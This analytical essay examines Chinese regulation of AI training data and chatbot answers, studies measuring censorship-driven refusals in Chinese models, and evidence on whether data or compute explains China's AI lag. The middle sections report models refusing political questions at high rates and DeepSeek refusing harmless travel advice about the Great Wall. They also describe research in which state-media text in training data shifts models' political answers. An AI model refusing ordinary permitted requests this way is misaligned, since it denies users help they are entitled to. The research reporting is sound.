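A legal ban on foreign or politically sensitive text could have done more damage than the firewall, because a VPN would not get around it. The draft rules of April 2023 looked severe. Article 7, in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), would have made companies responsible for the legality of their pretraining data and required them to be able to ensure that it was true, accurate, objective and diverse, although nobody can ensure that trillions of tokens from the web are true.

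In the June 2023 interview, Ding agreed that strict enforcement would constrain companies but expected the government to soften the data provisions, as it had done with an earlier cybersecurity law. Ding did not expect it to relax its demand that companies control politically sensitive content. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), issued that July, matched both expectations. Companies now had to take effective measures to improve the truth and accuracy of their data, but did not have to guarantee either. The measures also exempted organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the mainland public, but kept the requirement to uphold "core socialist values".

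TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, then made the data rules even more specific in a technical standard for the safety assessments that companies submit when they register. It published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) in October and the final version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the following February. A national standard based on it, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect in November 2025.

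| Document | Quality and illegal content | Foreign sources | Information blocked in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft measures, April 2023 | Companies must be able to ensure true and accurate data | No rule | No explicit ban |
| Interim Measures, July 2023 | Companies must take effective measures to improve truth and accuracy | No rule | No explicit ban |
| Draft technical standard, October 2023 | Blacklist for any source with over 5% illegal or unhealthy content | Companies must combine them reasonably with domestic sources | Ban on use in training |
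| Technical standard, February 2024 | No collection from or training on such a source | Same rule, if foreign data is necessary | Ban on use in training |
| National standard, November 2025 | Same 5% limit | Same rule | No ban in the chapter on training data |

The 5 per cent limit applies to each source separately. If 60,000 pages of a million-page forum contain illegal or unhealthy information, a developer must leave out the whole forum, including the 940,000 acceptable pages. If only 40,000 do, the developer must filter out those pages but may use the rest. Human reviewers must then accept at least 96 per cent of a sample of 4,000 or more items from the finished corpus, and at least 98 per cent of a larger sample must pass an automated check.

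The limit could therefore exclude a lot of harmless text from a developer's training data, but it covers more than political content. "Illegal and unhealthy" information includes incitement to subvert state power and content that harms the image of the state, as well as pornography, discrimination and breaches of copyright. Developers in other countries filter out some of the same material.

The provision on foreign sources sets no ratio, and its definition of foreign includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which published English translations of all three standards, read the October draft as requiring companies to add more foreign-language content. The final wording still permits such content but is less favourable to it, requiring that foreign data be necessary. The law therefore never limited developers to data from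 the censored Chinese web.

The ban on blocked information is potentially much harsher. L-Squared took it to cover all data sets on Hugging Face. That reading would also exclude Wikipedia, while a narrower one would cover only specific items that the authorities have ordered blocked. The training-data chapter of the 2025 standard does not include the ban. It may have moved to a companion standard on pretraining data, since the draft that CSET translated as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* treats criticism of Communist Party rule as a safety matter. CSET had not found a public copy of the final text when it published the translation.

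There is little public evidence of how strictly companies follow these rules. In a report on a 2025 enforcement campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, the internet regulator said that the start-up Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages. CSET, however, doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. Baidu, Alibaba and Baichuan helped write the 2024 standard, and DeepSeek helped write its successor. These companies are unlikely to have supported rules that would seriously weaken their own models.

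### Control of answers

The China Project's *ChatGPT and China* explained in April 2023 that, instead of removing political text from the corpus, a company could pretrain on uncensored data and then use human feedback to teach the model to avoid sensitive subjects. It warned that a model trained only on censored text might respond unpredictably when users raised forbidden subjects it had never seen. An earlier Baidu product, the image generator ERNIE-ViLG, roughly followed the first approach. Baidu said it had trained the generator on material from around the world, so Freedom House concluded that the developers had added the censorship themselves.

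Ding thought output control would still be a "huge burden". Training could not remove every forbidden answer, so Chinese companies would need a second stage of output checks that OpenAI would not need. Ding suggested these companies might concentrate on business software instead of public chatbots.

Under the 2024 standard, regulators expected at least 90 per cent of a model's answers to be acceptable in tests with at least 1,000 questions. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on a forbidden list and no more than 5 per cent of those on a permitted list. The permitted list had to include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. The limit on refusing permitted questions matters for capability because it prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses anything to do with China.

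Registration also took two or three months instead of the official 30 working days, according to Kevin Xu, who argued that such a delay could become a permanent gap. But engineers can work on the next model while officials examine the last one, so the delay need not grow with each release. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed registration, according to CEIAS, so companies had not given up on public products.

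In *Risk of censorship to China's AI leadership ambitions is overblown*, an essay in the South China Morning Post, Stanford student Marianne Lu argued that censorship constrains only public chatbots, while most of the economic and military gains will come from other uses. Lu's main example was a Huawei system that checks camera images from coal mines for signs of danger. This is weak evidence about language models, since recognising a fault in an image requires hardly any text. The general point is still sound, because a company that uses a model to write software will rarely ask it about politically sensitive subjects such as Xi Jinping.

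For ChinaTalk in early 2024, Nancy Yu tested the effect of output control using four Chinese models: Alibaba's Qianwen (the Chinese name for Qwen), Baichuan, DeepSeek and Yi. For the first three, Yu compared the open version on Hugging Face with the version on a Chinese site, where keyword filters and government rules applied more strictly. Yi was available only on Hugging Face. Each model responded to seven political statements and several open-ended questions in English and Chinese.

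The open version of Qianwen called mocking political leaders a matter of free speech, while the version on the Chinese site said it depended on the country's form of government. Both versions of DeepSeek supported the Party's position, so a filter on its website cannot have been the only cause. Yu thought the cause might be DeepSeek's training data or its thorough safety training. The company had set up a team of twenty people to write test cases for that safety training.

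All four models criticised China's semiconductor policy and made every point ChatGPT did. Yu found Qianwen and Baichuan close to ChatGPT on non-sensitive subjects. The clearest sign of wider damage was an answer about the rule of law from Qianwen's Chinese site. It included the phrase "the rule of Frosty" and stray Chinese words meaning "tomato trade", but this may have been an ordinary malfunction. The same version wrote an imaginary speech about China for Donald Trump, which the supposedly freer version refused to write. Some models reversed their answers when Yu repeated a question, so the test is too small to establish much about any one model.

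Pan and Xu's study is much larger. They took 145 questions about Chinese politics from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked pages of Chinese Wikipedia and events that censors had suppressed on social media. They put each question to five American and four Chinese models in 100 separate conversations. The Chinese models were Baichuan, Baidu's Ernie Bot and ChatGLM, all from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025.

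When Pan and Xu asked their questions in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 per cent, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent. Pan and Xu also tested every model except Ernie Bot in English. The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If Chinese training text were the main cause of the refusals, a model should have refused far more often in Chinese. Chinese and American models were also much closer on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering questions.

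These results are good evidence that Chinese companies train or filter their models to refuse. They are weaker evidence of gaps in the training data, because a model that does not know something is more likely to give a wrong answer than to refuse. The figures for wrong answers are mixed. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with about 8 per cent of Baichuan's and 6 to 10 per cent of the American models'. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. It is impossible to tell from that answer alone whether the model had never learned about Liu or had learned to avoid the subject.

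ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, came out before the July 2023 rules took effect. This timing is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain why it refused less, and they do not claim to have proved a causal link.

DeepSeek best illustrates the difference between capability and political truthfulness. It refused over a third of the political questions, yet Pan and Xu describe its January 2025 model, R1, as a match for the most advanced American models. Kevin Xu had expected those models to stay years ahead. Censorship of its answers sometimes made DeepSeek less useful on harmless subjects. For example, it refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

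### Chinese state media in American models

American developers collect Chinese text from the same web, so censorship and propaganda reach their models too. In the 2026 Nature paper *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this effect through six studies. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX for long passages that matched any of about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese government had scripted or distributed through an official app. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove most of this material by excluding those sites.

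Next, the researchers gave commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of them, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further pretraining Meta's Llama 2 on Chinese documents. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other state-controlled news on similar subjects had a smaller effect. Training on 64,000 scripted articles changed the model's description of China from an autocracy to a democracy. Llama 2's original training data contained relatively little Chinese text, so the effect on a large commercial model may be different.

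The commercial models' answers were consistent with the same thing having happened to them. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions, with the answers translated and unlabelled. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time, but their choices were close to chance for questions that were not about China. The researchers could not inspect the companies' training data, and Chinese writing produced without any state involvement might also be more favourable to China than English writing is. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and found that both language and the region a model came from affected its political judgements.

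American developers therefore share any handicap that state media in the corpus creates, and there is no sign that it makes their models less capable. Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison with another model as the judge and found the Chinese answer more favourable 72.6 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o, its much more capable successor.

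## Data against chips as the explanation of the gap

The Economist listed both hardware and data among its reasons for China's lag in 2023, and which of them mattered more was important for American policy. If Chinese companies lacked Chinese text, Washington had not caused the shortage and could not make it worse, but Beijing might ease it by opening the walled gardens. If the companies lacked compute, the computing power to train and run models, then the export controls of October 2022 might be holding them back, and American officials could tighten or relax those controls.

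Shortages of data and chips are hard to separate completely. Training a model of a given size takes roughly the same amount of computation per token, so a company that is short of chips cannot use all the text it has. A company with spare chips can use them to generate synthetic text. Good text also somewhat reduces the compute needed, because a model learns more from each token.

### The Foreign Affairs essay

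In June 2023 *Foreign Affairs* published *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, by Helen Toner of CSET, Jenny Xiao of Columbia University and Jeffrey Ding. They were answering a common objection to regulating AI, that rules that slowed American companies might help China catch up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised this objection in the US Senate the month before. According to CSET's summary, they thought the fear overblown because Chinese developers were behind and relied heavily on American research and technology.

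Chinese researchers had told Toner, Xiao and Ding that Chinese models were at least two or three years behind. Their essay gives several reasons for the gap. Chinese labs depended on American chips, and they adapted so much foreign research that they would probably slow down if foreign labs did. Censorship forced companies to restrict their chatbots with crude methods, which made the chatbots less useful. One Chinese chief executive joked that models could not count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest 1989. The draft rules of April 2023 would also have required developers to verify that their training material was true.

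That last reason is the only one about training data, and it concerns a legal duty that the government softened a month later. The essay does not mention a shortage of Chinese text, although Ding had described one to The China Project in February. Its policy argument depended on the lag being long, whatever the cause, since a lag due to scarce text would have left America just as free to regulate. Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote that China trailed by "years, not months", and this claim became the weakest part of their case.

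### What cut Chinese training short

Much of the essay's evidence on chips came from Ding and Xiao's April study of 26 Chinese models, *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*. Only three of the teams explicitly reported training without Nvidia chips. Two teams had cut their training short, which Ding and Xiao took as a sign that limited compute had hurt performance. Alibaba planned to train its PLUG model on 128 Nvidia chips for 120 days but reduced this to 35 days. Huawei's team stopped training the largest version of PanGu-α, with about 200 billion parameters, after 40 billion tokens.

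PanGu-α allows a rough test of the data-scarcity claim, because the same study describes a large Chinese corpus of the time. WuDaoCorpora, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had 2.3 terabytes of cleaned Chinese text. A Chinese character usually takes up three bytes, so

2.3 trillion bytes ÷ 3 bytes per character ≈ 770 billion characters

At one or two characters per token, that is about 380 to 770 billion tokens, 10 to 19 times as many as Huawei's team used to train PanGu-α. The team used its own corpus, so the comparison shows only how much Chinese text one institution could collect by 2021.

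A much longer training run would have needed more text than that. In 2022 the British lab DeepMind found, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers get the most from their compute with about 20 training tokens per parameter. For a model of PanGu-α's size, this means 4 trillion tokens, at least five times as many as WuDaoCorpora held. But chips would have run out first. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token:

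as trained: 6 × 200 billion × 40 billion ≈ 4.8 × 10²² operations
with 4 trillion tokens: 6 × 200 billion × 4 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations

Huawei would have needed a hundred times the compute it used, and at least ten times as much just to get through WuDaoCorpora once.

The example is much weaker evidence about data quality. WuDaoCorpora drew on encyclopedias, novels, news and scientific literature, and the word "cleaned" suggests that its builders had removed obvious junk, but we can't tell from this how its contents compared with the books and papers OpenAI used. A defender of the claim could still argue that PanGu-α would have been a better model if it had been trained on 40 billion tokens of better text.

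The October 2022 export controls cannot have shortened the two training runs, because both models came out in April 2021, although Huawei was already under separate US sanctions. Ding and Xiao do not explain why Alibaba shortened PLUG's training, and the reason may have been cost or a deadline. Other companies had enough chips at the time. The computer maker Inspur, for example, trained its Yuan 1.0 model, released in October 2021, with about 12 per cent more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-3.

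In the April study, Ding and Xiao also judged the best Chinese models "not far behind" Western ones, which is hard to reconcile with the gap of two or three years in the June essay. Their sample ended in 2022, and they compared models by parameter count and older benchmarks. A Baidu model had set a record in English on one of those benchmarks. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, probably too late for them to consider.

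### How long the lag turned out to be

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. Using data up to December 2025, it found that every leading model since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, well short of two years. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023. With a two-year lag, Chinese developers would have reached that level in March 2025, but DeepSeek's R1 had already scored 139 that January.

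Measurements from 2026 seem to contradict one another. Stanford University's annual AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7 per cent ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). In April the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's March figure was lower.

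A gap of a few per cent can also be a gap of many months. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 on Epoch's index and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, a difference of 7.4 points or 5 per cent. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's score had risen by 26.3 points in 33 months, or about 0.8 points a month, so

7.4 points ÷ 0.8 points per month ≈ 9 months

The percentage depends on where the scale starts. The number of months is easier to interpret, and the 2023 forecasts were also in months.

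The strongest evidence that the gap had closed came in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), tests by the evaluator Arena found that Kimi K3 beat the newest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. In Arena's broader text ranking, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. But Arena mostly measures which answers users prefer. That month, CAISI (2026) tested another Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, on difficult tasks and judged that it lagged behind the American frontier, though it had probably been the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release.

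By late November the mood had changed again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put China's possible lag at up to nine months. The headline lists export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation (training on another model's outputs) as causes, but does not mention scarce text.

| Date | Source | Estimated Chinese lag |
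|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Economist | Two or three years |
| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding | At least two or three years |
| November 2023 | Kevin Xu | Two to four years, possibly for good |
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Seven months on average |
| April 2026 | CAISI | About eight months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| November 2026 | Ahmed | Up to nine months |

In an October 2023 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, a guest predicted that China would lag "for a while" because of burdensome regulation and a lack of ambition among Chinese entrepreneurs. Scarce data played no part in the forecast. More than a year later, the guest reconsidered the prediction in a comment on ChinaTalk's translation of an interview with DeepSeek's founder, saying that the rules had become clearer and the culture had changed.

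### Models with equal compute

If a lack of good text were the main handicap, Chinese models should do worse than American models trained with the same compute. Two models from the summer of 2025 in Epoch AI's data suggest otherwise. Alibaba trained a reasoning version of Qwen 3 with an estimated 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI used about 4.9 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released 11 days later. Qwen scored 145.3 and gpt-oss-120b scored 139.6. OpenAI's flagship GPT-5, released the same week as gpt-oss-120b, scored 150 with perhaps 14 times the compute.

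This comparison covers only one pair of models, and their margins of error overlap slightly. gpt-oss-120b was not OpenAI's best model, and American models' outputs may have helped Alibaba. More compute also did not always produce a much better score. Epoch estimates, with great uncertainty, that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 100 times as much compute as the Qwen model, yet Grok 4 scored only two points higher. The comparison is evidence against a serious shortage of text, but it does not prove that chips explain the whole gap.

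### What Chinese developers said they lacked

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, addressed the question in a July 2024 interview, which appeared in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Liang said that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money, because money had never been its problem: "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He also estimated that the best Chinese labs needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because their model designs and training methods were weaker. They might also need twice as much training data for the same result, which would double the compute again:

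2 × 2 = 4 times the compute

Liang was describing how efficiently Chinese labs used data, not complaining of a shortage, and a lab can only train on twice as much text if it has that text. He did not name a cause of the inefficiency, but poor text could be one, so his remark gives some support to the version of the claim about data quality.

DeepSeek is an unusual test of export controls because its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought chips early. High-Flyer owned 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* counts only four other Chinese companies with that many at the time, all major technology firms. DeepSeek's success therefore does not rule out that the controls affected companies without such a stock. At a closed meeting on 26 January 2025, days after the release of R1, dozens of Chinese researchers and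 investors concluded that "no company has enough" compute, according to ChinaTalk.

Liang seems to have gone further in May 2026, at an investor meeting during DeepSeek's first outside fundraising. A transcript leaked in July. In *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, 李 and 温 (2026) reported for China's National Business Daily that an institutional investor in DeepSeek had vouched for the transcript. DeepSeek had not confirmed it. Bloomberg had not verified it either, but reported in a story carried by Fortune (2026) that DeepSeek had paused a further funding round, partly because the online reports had frustrated Liang.

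*DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* describes minutes, seen by Zhang, in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang, attributed every difference from American companies, in talent, models and applications, to compute. He put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind, a longer lag than outside testers had found, and said it had used about a twentieth of the leaders' computing power. The largest American models used about 800 billion parameters for each token, compared with tens of billions in China. According to 李 and 温, Liang also said that limited compute stopped DeepSeek from scaling up both the size of its model and the amount of data. That would mean DeepSeek had too few chips to find out whether it would run short of text.

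Liang was asking investors for money, much of it for chips, so he had a reason to stress compute. He also did not blame Washington for the whole shortage. By 2026 money had become a problem too. Even if DeepSeek had spent all of the 50 billion yuan (7.4 billion dollars) it had raised, it could not have trained a model as large as the largest American ones. Liang also complained that resources were divided among too many Chinese companies building models. He thought Huawei's latest systems were comparable to Nvidia's and that production capacity was the main constraint. If that is correct, US restrictions on chipmaking tools may now matter more than the ban on selling finished chips.

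### The data shortage of 2026

The Next Web reported in August 2026 that China was running short of good Chinese text, repeating a worry from 2023. Liang had described a different shortage in May. According to an unofficial translation of the leaked transcript in The Low Down (2026), he said the gap with American companies in the later stages of training lay mainly in high-quality annotation, in which people, often experts, write, correct or grade examples for a model to learn from. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were doing this work.

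Annotation is slow and expensive, and Liang said it cost as much in China as in the United States. His explanations of the shortage are hard to reconcile. He said in one answer that DeepSeek could not afford as much annotation as American companies, and in another that more money would hardly help, because OpenAI and Anthropic had started earlier and Chinese companies mainly needed time. He expected them to have the problem largely under control within a year.

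The shortage of expert annotators has little to do with the small number of Chinese websites or the Great Firewall, because a corrected program or a carefully checked proof is useful to a model whatever language its author speaks. Developers without enough experts can also train on examples from a stronger model, so the crackdown on distillation that Ahmed mentions could make annotation more important.

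The Chinese government's data programme has also expanded well beyond web text. In August 2025 the National Data Bureau announced 400 petabytes of data sets, most of which presumably consists of images, video and records from machines. Such data would add little to a chatbot's general knowledge, but it could be valuable for inspecting factory parts or training robots, the kind of narrow task for which Kai-Fu Lee's 2018 argument still holds.
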